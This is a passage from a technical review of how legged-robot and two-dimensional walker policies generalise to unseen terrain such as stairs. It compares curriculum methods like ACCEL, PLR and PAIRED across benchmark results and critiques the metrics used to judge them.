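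These possibilities can lead to the same result on a short staircase and very different results on a long one:

| Assumption | Success on 5 steps | Success on 18 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The walker always has a 95% chance of passing the next step | 77% | 40% |
| The chance is 99% in half of the runs and 90% in the other half | 77% | 49% |
| The chance starts at 97% and falls by one percentage point per step | 77% | 11% |

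Researchers could distinguish these cases by recording the step where each robot falls. If the fall rate among robots that reach the tenth step is higher than the fall rate on the first, errors are probably building up. If it is lower, the weaker runs probably ended before then.

Developers sometimes make training stairs irregular so that a policy cannot rely on identical steps. Siekmann and colleagues varied each step's height and depth by up to 1 cm. *StairMaster* (2026), which trains four-legged robots on hollow stairs, randomises step heights and the gaps between treads to prevent the policy from memorising a gait.

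### New to the designer or new to the agent?

A staircase is a new object to the test's designer, but the agent receives only sensor readings. As a two-dimensional walker approaches the stairs, the first riser may produce much the same range readings as the side of a stump. The readings differ later, when the ground stays high and another riser follows.

The generator of Gilewicz and colleagues, for example, cannot build an upward staircase with 6 cm steps, but its blocks can lie up to 6 cm above or below the surrounding ground, so two neighbouring blocks can differ in height by 12 cm. These robots have therefore already encountered single 6 cm edges, but not a regular flight of them.

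Some changes that look drastic to a person may be manageable for the agent. Lee and colleagues trained ANYmal only on rigid simulated ground with a few kinds of profile, such as hills and steps, yet the real robot walked through mud, snow and rubble. Its controller receives measurements only of the robot's own body, so mud and snow may have registered as a mixture of slips and trapped feet, which also occur on rigid ground.

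The reverse can also happen. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play Amidar, a video game similar to Pac-Man. The player earns points by covering the line segments of a grid while avoiding five enemies. In one test, the researchers marked a single segment as already covered before the game began. This left the agent no further from finishing the level, but its score dropped to about a tenth of its previous level.

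To describe such cases, Witty and colleagues divide the possible states of a task into three groups, using a small probability α as a threshold:

- *On-policy* states are those that the agent reaches with a probability above α when it follows its own policy from a normal start.
- *Off-policy* states are those that some other policy would reach with a probability above α, but the agent's own policy does not.
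- *Unreachable* states are valid states that no policy reaches from a normal start with a probability above α.

They illustrate this with a grid on which the agent moves one square to the right at every turn, either straight or diagonally. The agent can never get to the squares in the upper left corner, but it could still reach the goal if someone placed it there.

The researchers created off-policy states in Amidar by making the agent take 10 or 20 random actions, or by letting it take over a game from a person or another agent. For unreachable states, they had to change the game itself, for example by moving an enemy or adding a line segment. The agent did worst when some segments were already covered or the player started in a random place, and in those cases it mostly stood still. Agents trained on these versions from the start earned 77% and 90% of the normal score, so the versions were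 playable. Starting each training game with up to 50 random actions nearly doubled the original agent's score in all the unreachable conditions.

In a walking task, the state includes both the body and the terrain. No policy can change the terrain, so every state on a staircase is unreachable for a walker whose generator has no stairs. Rare terrain can be unreachable too. In the benchmark of Gilewicz and colleagues, levels with "stairs alone" come up about once in a million draws, so they are unreachable for any α above that frequency. A walker can also enter an off-policy state on familiar ground, for example if a push leaves it leaning backwards with one foot on an edge. A new staircase can combine unfamiliar terrain with an unfamiliar body position, because the first step may leave the body in a position it hasn't learned to handle just as it has to climb the second.

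### How to check whether a terrain is new

The simplest check is whether the training generator can build the terrain. The test suite of Gilewicz and colleagues has seven types of terrain with four levels of difficulty each:

| Test terrain | Values tested | Values within the training limits |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | 2, 4, 6, 8 cm | 2, 4 cm |
| Stairs down | 2, 4, 6, 8 cm | All |
| Slopes up | 5, 10, 15, 20° | 5, 10, 15° |
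| Slopes down | 5, 10, 15, 20° | All |
| Random blocks | ±2, 4, 6, 8 cm | ±2, 4, 6 cm |
| Waves | ±2, 4, 6, 8 cm | All heights, but not the regular pattern |
| Trenches | 5, 10, 15, 20 cm wide | None, because of their depth and spacing |

This check places 16 of the 28 test terrains within the training limits. The check is exact, but it doesn't account for how often training included such terrain. It also counts a stair edge and a block edge as unrelated, even if they feel the same to the robot.

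A researcher can instead compare the local height map, which covers the patch of ground just ahead of the robot, with those of patches from training. The distance to the most similar training patch measures novelty, so a stair edge that looks like a block edge seen in training gets a low score. But this measure can exaggerate small differences, since moving an edge by a few centimetres changes many height readings at once. It also ignores the order of the patches, so a flight of 50 steps may score as no more novel than a flight of five because both may contain the same local patches.

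A height map also doesn't include the robot's speed. In *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion*, Singh, Aluckal and colleagues (2026) compared a simple terrain check, based on how much the heights ahead vary, with a method that also uses the commanded speed. This method predicts where the robot's feet will land, using 60 slightly different versions of a neural network, and treats disagreement between the predictions as a sign of novelty. The network had trained only on flat ground at constant speed. When a real four-legged robot crossed low boards, the terrain check reacted mainly near the raised surface, while the disagreement also increased when the speed changed.

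A useful check should flag places where the predictions are worse. In simulation, the network's errors were larger in the flagged sections in all nine runs. On the real robot, this was true in only three of nine runs, compared with one of nine for the terrain check. Adding speed to the check helped, but neither check was reliable outside simulation.

Witty and colleagues measured how far test states were from training states by comparing the activity they produced in the last layer of the agent's network. The agent did worst in the states furthest from training. This measure reflects what the network has learned to distinguish, so two very different situations will appear close together if the network treats them as the same.

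Another check is to train a model to compress and reconstruct the training terrain, then measure its error on new terrain. A large error suggests that the new terrain contains unfamiliar shapes. The network that Castillo and colleagues used to compress height maps could do this.

Sun and colleagues tested three related models that build a height map from camera images and the robot's movements. They trained all three on 8 m scenes and then tested them on descending stairs in 10 m scenes. The best model's average height error rose from 2.0 to 4.3 cm, while the errors of the other two rose from 8.4 to 26.4 cm and from 11.7 to 27.1 cm. A longer staircase can be new to a model even if each step is familiar. But the best model made smaller errors on the new scenes than the others made on familiar ones, so an error is informative only when compared with the same model's error on training terrain.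 Each model was also paired with its own walking policy, so some of the increase may come from differences in how the robots moved.

A low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the policy can handle the terrain. A high, plain step is easy to reconstruct but may be impossible to climb. Errors can also be high on harmless terrain, as may happen with fine gravel. Height maps contain no information about friction, so a familiar staircase covered in ice would look like ordinary training terrain.

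## How did two-dimensional walkers fare on stairs they had never seen?

The two-dimensional BipedalWalker is well suited to tests of structural change because researchers can switch off stairs in its terrain generator and leave everything else as it is. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder and colleagues trained some walkers with stairs and others without, then tested both groups on the same kind of staircase. With the best training method, both groups did worse on stairs than on stumps, gaps or rough ground, so it is hard to say how much of the failure of walkers trained without stairs came from never having seen them.

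### The walker and its terrain

According to Gymnasium, none of the walker's 24 observations gives its position on the course. The policy in these experiments also has no memory, so each movement depends only on the current readings. Walking the whole course earns about 300 points, and a fall subtracts 100.

The full generator has eight parameters. Stump height, gap width and stair height take two each, a minimum and a maximum, and the generator draws the size of each obstacle from between them. Roughness and the number of steps take one each. The five-parameter version leaves out the three parameters for stairs. All lengths are in the simulation's own units:

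| Feature | Easiest starting values | Highest value | Value in the single-obstacle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 0 to 0.4 | 5 | 2 |
| Gap width | 0 to 0.8 | 10 | 5 |
| Roughness | 0 to 0.6 | 10 | 5 |
| Stair height | 0 to 0.4 | 5 | 2 |
| Steps per flight | 1 | 9 | 5 |

Each single-obstacle test contains only one of these features. A separate test, the standard "Hardcore" course, mixes stumps, gaps and stairs. Its stairs are low; *TRACED* gives their height as 1 unit, up or down, with three to five steps in a flight.

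### How four methods choose training levels

This terrain became a common testbed through *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), which trains many walkers at once, each paired with its own level. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) describes POET's main loop in three steps. POET first makes new levels by altering those whose walkers have reached a minimum score. It then trains each walker on its own level. Finally, it tries every walker on every level, and if another walker beats the one paired with a level, a copy of the better walker replaces it. POET also discards new levels that are too easy or too hard, and favours those whose parameters differ from those of earlier levels.

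POET produces a collection of specialists. One of them learned to descend a course with very high steps. Direct training on that course never scored more than 24 points in five runs, and POET's threshold for success is 230. So the walker's body can cope with steep stairs, at least downwards, if the training suits them. But the method needs a lot of computing. A full run of its successor, described in *Enhanced POET* (2020), took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

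ALP-GMM trains a single walker, mostly on terrain where the walker's performance is changing. *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* (2019) introduced it for courses with stumps. After each episode, the program compares the return with earlier returns on similar terrain. A large change in either direction means the walker is learning or forgetting something there. The program then fits several sets of overlapping clusters to recent terrain parameter values and keeps the set that fits best, as *Trying AGAIN instead of Trying Longer* (2020) describes. It draws most new levels from clusters with large changes and the rest at random.

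*Prioritized level replay*, or PLR, stores useful levels and returns to them. The version in these experiments tries to find levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the walker's own return. Nobody knows the best possible return, so PLR estimates regret from errors in the walker's predictions. During training, a second network predicts the return *V*(*s*) still to come from each state *s*. If the walker then receives reward *r<sub>k</sub>* and moves to the next state, the prediction error is

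$$\delta_k = r_k + \gamma V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k),$$

where γ is 0.99 and gives slightly less weight to later rewards. For example, if the network predicts 100 points, and the next step brings 2 points and a new prediction of 110, the error is 2 + 0.99 × 110 − 100 = 10.9. For each time step *t*, PLR adds up the current error and all later ones, giving less weight to distant errors:

$$A_t = \delta_t + 0.891\,\delta_{t+1} + 0.891^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

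The factor 0.891 is γ multiplied by a second constant, 0.9. The level's score, called its *positive value loss*, is the average of *A<sub>t</sub>* over the episode, with negative values replaced by zero. Only results better than predicted raise the score, so a level on which the walker always falls, as the network predicts, scores close to zero even if a better walker could cross it.

The original method, in *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), used the absolute size of the errors. In both versions, high-scoring levels come up more often, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that levels the walker has not tried for a long time do too. New levels still come from random draws, which seldom produce a useful level when there are many parameters.

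ACCEL, the curriculum of Parker-Holder and colleagues, uses the same score but also alters stored levels, making three random edits at a time that each raise or lower one parameter. It usually starts from the easiest values in the table above, so the terrain gets harder gradually. PLR and ACCEL are also among the fourteen methods that Gilewicz and colleagues compared on four-legged robots.

### Walkers trained without stairs

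In the five-parameter experiment, Parker-Holder and colleagues trained ten walkers with each of three methods for 50,000 updates of the policy. Every walker then made 100 attempts at each test. There were also 1,000 attempts on "extreme" levels, which had to include stump heights of at least 2.4, gap widths of at least 6 and roughness of at least 4.5. The average shares of solved attempts were as follows:

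| Test | Stairs present? | ACCEL | PLR | ALP-GMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough ground | No | 73% | 23% | 13% |
| Gaps | No | 61% | 20% | 58% |
| Stumps | No | 44% | 4% | 7% |
| Extreme levels | No | 12% | 1% | 2% |
| Hardcore | Yes, 1 unit high | 65% | 21% | 20% |
| Stairs | Yes, 2 units high | 12% | 2% | 1% |

ACCEL's walkers did far worse on stairs than on stumps of the same height. The standard errors were 2 percentage points for stairs and 8 for stumps, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Skill at crossing gaps didn't carry over to stairs either. ALP-GMM's walkers almost matched ACCEL's on gaps but solved only 1% of the stairs.

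Walkers trained with PLR and ALP-GMM rarely got past stumps, which they had practised on, so they had little chance on stairs. Their stairs scores are therefore weak evidence of how they handle new structures. ACCEL's walkers had the best stairs result of the three, 12%, but they also did better on every other test, so the comparison doesn't show that ACCEL has a special advantage on unfamiliar terrain.

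ACCEL's walkers solved 12% of the extreme levels, the same share as on stairs, even though the extreme levels contain only familiar kinds of obstacle. Large stumps and gaps on rough ground can therefore lower the score as much as a completely new structure, so one cannot tell from the two scores alone which test was out-of-distribution.

The Hardcore result supports the same conclusion. The five-parameter walkers had never encountered stairs of any height, but those trained with ACCEL solved 65% of Hardcore's mixed courses, which they could hardly have done without getting over some low flights. Evidently the walkers could manage some unseen stairs, and the 2-unit steps of the stairs test may have caused much of the trouble because they were higher.

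This evidence is indirect because the Hardcore score doesn't separate stairs from other obstacles, or climbing from descending. Although the walkers never trained on Hardcore, it still influenced how they learned, because the researchers had used it to choose the learning rate and other training settings. They chose these settings using walkers trained by domain randomisation, then applied the same settings to every method.

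Parker-Holder and colleagues also tested the ACCEL walkers on six of the hardest parameter settings that POET had produced and solved. These settings again had no stairs, and each walker made 100 attempts per setting. The average success rates were 0%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 3% and 12%. Nine of the ten walkers succeeded at least once.

POET's specialists had an easier task in one respect, because each had solved a single level with a fixed seed, while ACCEL's walkers faced a new seed on every attempt. A specialist might fail if the same obstacles moved to different places. ACCEL's walkers could rarely manage terrain this hard, but their low scores therefore do not prove that they were less capable in general.

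### Walkers trained with stairs

The eight-parameter experiment, in which the test stairs lie within the training range, provides the most important comparison. The researchers again trained ten walkers per method, this time for 30,000 updates, and reported average returns:

| Test | ACCEL, easy start | ACCEL, full-range start | PLR | Domain randomisation | ALP-GMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough ground | 248.9 | 211.7 | 126.7 | 52.3 | 44.7 |
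| Hardcore | 236.0 | 163.3 | 82.6 | 23.8 | 29.7 |
| Stumps | 188.8 | 44.6 | 7.5 | −5.4 | −22.4 |
| Gaps | 133.3 | 49.6 | 46.2 | 11.0 | 98.8 |
| Stairs | 91.7 | 59.4 | 48.0 | 23.3 | 22.1 |

With an easy start, ACCEL's walkers did worst on stairs, even though their training now included stairs. If the same staircase is hard for walkers that can practise on stairs, its difficulty must explain some failures among walkers that cannot. The 12% score in the five-parameter experiment therefore reflects both the novelty of the stairs and their difficulty, in unknown proportions.

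Part of the difficulty probably comes from the way the steps follow one another. In the original ALP-GMM experiments, walkers usually managed the highest stumps when they were far apart or very close together, and had more trouble with spacings in between. A walker without memory may also be at a disadvantage on stairs, as Siekmann and colleagues found with the two-legged robot Cassie.

But in the other four columns, walkers got their lowest return on stumps, not stairs. Most of those walkers did poorly on all the large obstacles, and Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that some may have learned to brace themselves against a fall instead of walking. Their returns are therefore weak evidence of how hard each obstacle is for a capable walker. The evidence that stairs are especially hard comes mainly from one method.

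An agent may also get little practice on stairs that are within the training range. An ACCEL edit changes stump height or stair height by 0.2 units, or the number of steps by one. Raising the maximum stump height from its starting value of 0.4 units to 2 takes a net total of eight upward edits. A five-step flight with 2-unit steps needs eight such edits to the maximum stair height and four more to the number of steps. Other things being equal, the test's stairs would appear later in training than its stumps. The low return could partly reflect this lack of practice.

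We also can't subtract one experiment's result from the other's to find the effect of novelty. The five-parameter walkers had two-thirds more updates, and they could spend all their practice on stumps, gaps and rough ground. The more serious problem is that one result is measured in solved attempts and the other in returns.

A return of 91.7 is compatible with a wide range of solved rates. Suppose that a solved attempt earns at least 230 points, as in POET, and that a failed one loses no more than 100. If *p* is the share of solved attempts, then

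$$230p - 100(1-p) \leq 91.7, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \leq 0.58.$$

The share of attempts solved could be as high as 58% or as low as zero. A walker that always fell 64% of the way along the course would earn about 0.64 × 300 − 100 = 92 points without solving any attempt. The walkers trained with stairs may even have solved fewer than 12% of the test courses.

The word "solved" is also confusing because it can describe either a policy or an attempt. Gym's *BipedalWalker v2* page uses it only for an average of 300 points over 100 consecutive attempts. By that standard, none of the ACCEL walkers solved Hardcore.

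A better experiment would train both groups for the same number of updates, test them on the same staircases, and report both measures for each group. The gap between the groups would show how much leaving stairs out of training hurts performance. A third group, trained only on the test staircase, would roughly indicate the best score this body and learning method could achieve.

For Hardcore, Parker-Holder and colleagues trained a walker directly on the course for a billion time steps. It scored 239, almost the same as ACCEL's 236, which suggests that ACCEL had come close to the limit of the learning method on that course. Without an equivalent result for stairs, we can't tell whether 91.7 is near the limit or far below it.

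### Later tests on the same stairs

Later papers reused the stairs test, but most of them included stairs in training. Teoh, Li and Varakantham argue in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) that regret alone can keep a walker on a narrow range of levels. Their method, CENIE, also rewards novelty. It models the walker's recent combinations of observations and actions, and gives high scores to levels that produce unlikely combinations. They added this score to PLR and ACCEL, weighting novelty and regret equally.

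After 30,000 updates, ACCEL with CENIE did better than plain ACCEL on five of the six tests, including stairs, and equally well on rough ground. The paper plots the stairs returns but doesn't give the numbers. ACCEL with CENIE also did better on the tests than PLR with CENIE, even though, by the researchers' measure, it covered only 47.6% of the possible combinations of observations and actions, compared with 55.3% for PLR with CENIE.

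Teoh and colleagues' training generator had the same limits as ACCEL's eight-parameter version, so the test stairs were again within the training range, even though they call the tests "held-out". The walkers therefore improved on a known kind of terrain, which doesn't show that novelty scores help with unseen structures. The same paper includes a true out-of-distribution test in a car-racing task, where the training generator draws each track as a curve with 12 control points, too few to reproduce the Formula One circuits in the test.

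*TRACED* also trained with all eight parameters, so its stairs were held-out only in the loose sense. Its method adds two things to ACCEL's level score: how badly a model predicts the walker's next observation, and how much practice on one level seems to help with others. The paper counts an attempt as solved if the return exceeds 230. After 10,000 updates, the stairs results were:

| Method | Average return | Solved attempts |
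|---|---|---|
| ADD, which generates levels with a diffusion model | −5.9 | 0% |
| PLR | −7.2 | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | −17.6 | 0% |
| The new method in *TRACED* | −29.0 | 3% |
| ACCEL with CENIE | −30.4 (estimated) | not given |
| ACCEL | −38.7 | 3% |

The methods rank in nearly opposite orders by return and by solved rate. ACCEL had the lowest return but tied for the highest solved rate, and the three methods with the best returns never solved the stairs. A walker that tries to climb usually incurs the 100-point penalty, which it could avoid by stopping before the first step. Ranking methods by return can therefore favour walkers that never attempt the staircase.

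The new method's advantage over ACCEL is also uncertain. Their returns differ by 9.7 points, but each has a standard error of about 10, and their solved rates are equal. The figure for CENIE is even less reliable. No public code was available, so the researchers estimated it by multiplying their own ACCEL results by a ratio from the CENIE paper. Ratios of these returns are not meaningful because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. A different penalty for falling would shift the returns and change the ratio.

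ACCEL's scores on stairs are hard to reconcile between papers. It earned 91.7 points in 2022, but in *TRACED* it scored −38.7 after 10,000 updates and −46.3 after 20,000. *TRACED* used the same test and the code published by ACCEL's developers, but collected experience from 4 simulated walkers in parallel instead of 16, so each update drew on much less data. Its longer ACCEL runs used 347 million time steps, about a sixth of the 2.07 billion in the original experiment.

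The shortfall extended beyond stairs. After 20,000 updates, ACCEL's return was −67.2 on stumps, compared with 188.8 in the original paper, and −64.9 on gaps, compared with 133.3. On rough ground it came much closer to the original result, with 213.5 compared with 248.9. This pattern fits a walker that has learned to cross uneven ground but has had too little training for large obstacles. The team compared its new method with ACCEL using more parallel agents only in a maze task, where the new method still did better.

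Less data may not be the only reason. Teoh and colleagues used 16 parallel walkers and 30,000 updates, like the original experiment, but their best method reached only about 55% of the maximum score across the tests. The original paper reported almost 75% for plain ACCEL. Because runs of the same method can differ this much, researchers need to retrain the older method with the same amount of data as the new one, rather than use a stairs score from another paper as the baseline.

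## Does success on familiar terrain predict success on held-out terrain?

Policies that do well on levels from their training generator usually do well on held-out levels too, but the correlation is too weak to predict which of several good policies will do best there. The most detailed evidence comes from a benchmark by Gilewicz and colleagues, who trained five simulated four-legged robots with fourteen ways of choosing levels and tested every policy on both random and held-out terrain. Most of the held-out terrain lies within the training ranges, so their results need careful interpretation.

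### The robots and the tests

The robots are Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, Boston Dynamics' Spot, and W01-TEK, which a team at Wrocław University of Science and Technology built. The researchers trained each combination of robot and method five times with different random seeds, for 350 runs in total. W01-TEK trained for 300 million time steps per run and the others for a billion. All the policies are blind, so a robot detects a step in the ground only when a foot touches it.

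The main test of familiar terrain uses 2,048 random levels drawn from the full training range and reduced to a quarter of their difficulty. The held-out terrain is the suite already described, with seven terrain families at four strengths each. Each of the 28 cells contains 64 levels, and a policy's suite score is its average success over all the cells.

A robot succeeds if it never falls and finishes at least 1 m from its starting point (lengths are again for a robot of reference size). The first 0.55 m is flat and the terrain reaches its full height at 0.75 m, so a slow robot can succeed after covering only 25 cm of full-height terrain, provided it stays upright until time runs out. On a staircase with steps 30 cm wide, it has to climb at most one step. The suite's stair results are therefore weak evidence of how well a robot climbs long flights.

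### How the fourteen methods choose levels

Three of the methods are forms of domain randomisation, and none of them uses the robot's results to choose levels. Full-range randomisation draws levels from the whole training range. Easy randomisation reduces every level to a tenth of its difficulty, and mixed randomisation gives each level a random difficulty between flat and full.

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced the *terrain curriculum* for thousands of simulated robots that train side by side. Each robot starts on one type of terrain at some difficulty, which increases by a step if the robot walks past the edge of its patch. Gilewicz and colleagues describe this as the standard method for legged robots. In their version, 32 copies of the robot share one random level throughout the run, with eleven possible difficulties from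 flat to full. If at least half of the copies succeed, the difficulty rises by a tenth. If they cover less than half the commanded distance on average, it drops by a tenth. A group that passes full difficulty moves to a random difficulty.

There are 256 such groups, so a whole run uses at most about 2,600 different levels, compared with about 104,000 for full-range randomisation on most of the robots.

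*Sampling for Learnability*, or SFL, looks for levels that the robot passes sometimes. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, score a level on which a share *p* of attempts succeed as

$$\text{learnability} = p\,(1-p).$$

The score multiplies *p*, the chance of a successful attempt to learn from, by 1 − *p*, the room for improvement. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when 16 of 32 copies succeed, drops to 0.03 when 31 succeed, and is zero when all or none do. Rutherford and colleagues proposed it after finding that, in a simulated navigation task, the usual estimates of regret were often high for levels the agent had already mastered. Their method regularly rebuilds its store of levels from a large random sample. Gilewicz and colleagues instead put the learnability score into PLR, the replay method from the two-dimensional experiments, so their SFL results apply to this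 simplified version.

In PAIRED, from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), a neural network designs levels for training two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist. The network's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. An impossible level gives no reward because both agents fail, so the network has to find levels that the antagonist can manage and the protagonist cannot. Those levels get harder as the protagonist improves.

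The remaining methods are PLR, ACCEL and six variants. Two variants of PAIRED add imitation. In one, the protagonist copies the antagonist, and in the other, they copy each other. A third PAIRED variant replaces the level-designing network with ACCEL's store of edited levels. ACCEL-grow pushes edited levels up to 30% further from flat, and ACCEL-SFL combines this with the learnability score. ACCEL-LP scores each level by learning progress, the change in the robot's average return since it last visited that level. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Li and Hutter, 2026) used learning progress to train the four-legged ANYmal D to run at 2.5 m/s over stairs, slopes and gravel.

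### Good on one test, mediocre on the other

The two tests disagree most clearly on Go1 and Barkour. These are average success rates in percent over the five seeds:

| Method | Go1, random levels | Go1, suite | Barkour, random levels | Barkour, suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-range randomisation | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Easy randomisation | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
| Mixed randomisation | 61.2 | 42.5 | 36.4 | 34.2 |
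| Terrain curriculum | 62.3 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 |
| PLR | 45.9 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| SFL | 45.1 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 45.2 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 |
| ACCEL-LP | 64.0 | 40.4 | 59.0 | 30.1 |
| PAIRED | 28.9 | 37.3 | 23.0 | 27.1 |

On Go1, easy randomisation and the terrain curriculum are nearly tied on random levels but 7.2 points apart on the suite. The standard deviation between seeds is under one point for both suite scores, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The tie may be partly an artefact, because some of the test commands make Go1 turn so much that even a perfect walker would reach the required distance on only about 70% of levels. That limit leaves good policies little room to differ. On Barkour, SFL solves only 31.1% of random levels, about half as many as the terrain curriculum, yet has the best suite score of all fourteen methods. The limit can't explain this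 result, because it is about 95% on Barkour.

A rank correlation gives a fuller picture. It is 1 if two tests put the methods in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The following values come from the published averages, and the third column gives the suite points a developer would lose by choosing the method with the best random-level score:

| Robot | Best on random levels → best on suite | Points lost | Rank correlation, all 14 methods | Without PAIRED and its variants |
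|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | ACCEL-grow → ACCEL-grow | 0 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Go1 | ACCEL-LP → terrain curriculum | 5.4 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Go2 | Terrain curriculum → ACCEL | 5.7 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Barkour | Terrain curriculum → SFL | 2.4 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Spot | PAIRED with two-way imitation → the same | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

All the correlations are positive, so results on the random levels do help predict results on the suite. On the first four robots, however, much of the correlation comes from PAIRED and its variants, which mostly do badly on both tests. On Barkour, the ranking of the other ten methods on random levels barely predicts their ranking on the suite.

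Although the leader changes on three robots, at least one method on every robot is in the top group for both tests. Gilewicz and colleagues define a test's top group as the method with the highest average and every method not significantly below it. The terrain curriculum is in both top groups on Go1 and Barkour, for example, and ACCEL is in both on Go2. Over all five robots and four test sets (random levels at quarter, half and full difficulty, plus the suite), the terrain curriculum is in 13 of the 20 top groups, ACCEL in 11 and full-range randomisation in none.

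Top groups also have a weakness, though, because methods with erratic results get into them more easily. On W01-TEK's random levels, PAIRED with two-way imitation is in the top group with an average of 70.3% and a standard deviation of 26.4 points. Easy randomisation averages 90.2% but is excluded because its results vary so little between seeds that its small deficit counts as significant.

The ranking of methods also differs between robots. PAIRED with two-way imitation leads every test on Spot but solves only 0.2% of random levels on Go2. Spot's ranking on random levels is unrelated or even opposite to those of the other four robots, which are broadly similar. Spot's scores are all so low, from 14.1% to 17.9%, that its ranking may reflect which method fails least badly on terrain that is too hard for all of them.

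### Steps and trenches

The capability envelopes, the largest sizes of each feature that a policy passes half the time, help explain why the two tests disagree. Upward steps and gaps separate the methods most clearly:

| Robot | Upward steps: full-range randomisation | Upward steps: easy randomisation | Upward steps: best method | Gaps: full-range randomisation | Gaps: easy randomisation | Gaps: best method |
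|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 4.0 cm | 4.6 cm | 5.0 cm (six methods) | 5.4 cm | 5.5 cm | 5.7 cm |
| Go1 | 3.0 cm | 3.5 cm | 4.1 cm (terrain curriculum) | 0 | 2.1 cm | 2.7 cm (ACCEL-LP) |
| Go2 | 1.6 cm | 1.8 cm | 2.4 cm (ACCEL) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Barkour | 3.1 cm | 3.5 cm | 4.4 cm (SFL) | 0 | 1.5 cm | 1.5 cm (easy randomisation, ACCEL-LP) |
| Spot | 0.5 cm | 0.6 cm | 1.2 cm (PAIRED with two-way imitation) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

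An envelope of zero means the policy failed even at the smallest size, which for gaps is 1 cm. Among the four robots other than W01-TEK, this happened in 42 of the 56 combinations of robot and method. Narrow trenches are a severe test because the generator always makes them 15 cm deep. Lowering a level's difficulty makes its trenches narrower but not shallower.

Nearly every random level contains such a trench, up to 1.5 cm wide at quarter difficulty, and on Barkour a method's ability to cross it seems to decide its random-level score. The six methods with a gap envelope above zero solve 51.1% to 60.1% of the random levels, while the eight with an envelope of zero, including SFL, solve 20.9% to 36.4%. On Go1, too, the methods rank in almost the same order on random levels as they do by gap envelope.

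Being able to cross a 1 cm trench probably earns few points on the suite, because only four of its 28 cells have trenches and the narrowest is 5 cm wide, more than three times the best gap envelope on Barkour. The suite rewards other skills, and SFL has the best envelopes on Barkour for upward steps and blocks and reaches the end of the range for upward slopes. Its rise from mediocre to first place therefore looks like a result of the different mix of obstacles, not evidence that it handles unfamiliar terrain especially well.

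This fits Rutherford and colleagues' complaint that hand-designed test levels in general are chosen arbitrarily, so a score on them may not represent performance elsewhere. If the suite had contained three families of stairs and one of slopes, the top scorer might have been different.

### How much of the suite is out of range?

As the earlier check against the training limits found, the generator could have built 16 of the 28 cells in the "OOD suite". The other 12 fall into two groups:

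| Relation to the training generator | Cells | Share of the suite score |
|---|---|---|
| Larger than any trained size | 7: upward steps of 6 and 8 cm, the 20° upward slope, trenches 10, 15 and 20 cm wide, blocks of ±8 cm | 25.0 points |
| A trained size, in a form the generator cannot build | 5: all four wave heights, and the 5 cm trench with its different depth and spacing | 17.9 points |
| The generator could build it | 16 | 57.1 points |

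So only seven cells test sizes larger than those in training. The terrain in the 16 cells of the last row did occur in training, but rarely, because each cell has one feature on otherwise flat ground.

Each cell is worth about 3.6 points, so a policy could fail every level in the seven out-of-range cells and still score 75%. The highest suite score in the study is 59.0%, by ACCEL-grow on W01-TEK, so no average is high enough to show that a policy passed even one level beyond the trained sizes. ACCEL-grow must have passed some levels outside the last row, because its score exceeds 57.1%, but waves alone would account for that.

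Two different policies can also get the same average. A policy that succeeds in 60% of attempts on the 21 cells of trained size and in none on the other 7 averages 45%. A policy that succeeds in 45% of attempts on every cell has the same average, although it is far better at extrapolation. The paper reports only the mean over the 28 cells. Separate figures for the three groups would let readers tell such policies apart.

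The 7.2-point difference on Go1 may also be unrelated to extrapolation. It equals about two cells. Go1's envelope for upward steps is 3.5 cm with easy randomisation and 4.1 cm with the terrain curriculum, and for blocks it is 3.5 and 4.0 cm. The suite has a staircase with 4 cm steps and a set of ±4 cm blocks, both well within the training range. The terrain curriculum's policies should just manage these, and the others should fail more often.

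The suite is sometimes easier than the training levels. On Go1, policies trained with full-range randomisation solve 30.2% of the suite but only 3.9% of full-difficulty random levels, which are exactly what they trained on. Their generalisation gap (training success rate minus suite success rate) is therefore about −26 percentage points. The gap is negative because the training levels were harder than the test, so it doesn't show that the policies generalise well.

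### Familiar to which policy?

Random levels at a quarter of full difficulty count as familiar because they lie within the training range, but most of these policies had an unusual diet. Since full-range randomisation draws every parameter independently, the chance that slope, steps, bumps, gaps and blocks all fall within the quarter of their range nearest to flat is

$$\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^5 = \frac{1}{1{,}024}.$$

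Only about one training level in a thousand is therefore as gentle as the test levels. The average training level has a slope of about 9.5°, 3.4 cm steps, 5 cm bumps, 3 cm gaps and 3 cm blocks, all on the same patch of ground.

Policies trained with easy randomisation have the opposite problem, because their training levels stop at a tenth of full difficulty. A quarter-difficulty level stays within those limits only if all eight parameters do, which happens with probability 0.4<sup>8</sup>, or about once in 1,500 levels. Nearly all the "familiar" test levels are therefore out-of-distribution for these policies, but the policies still solve 61.6% of them on Go1.

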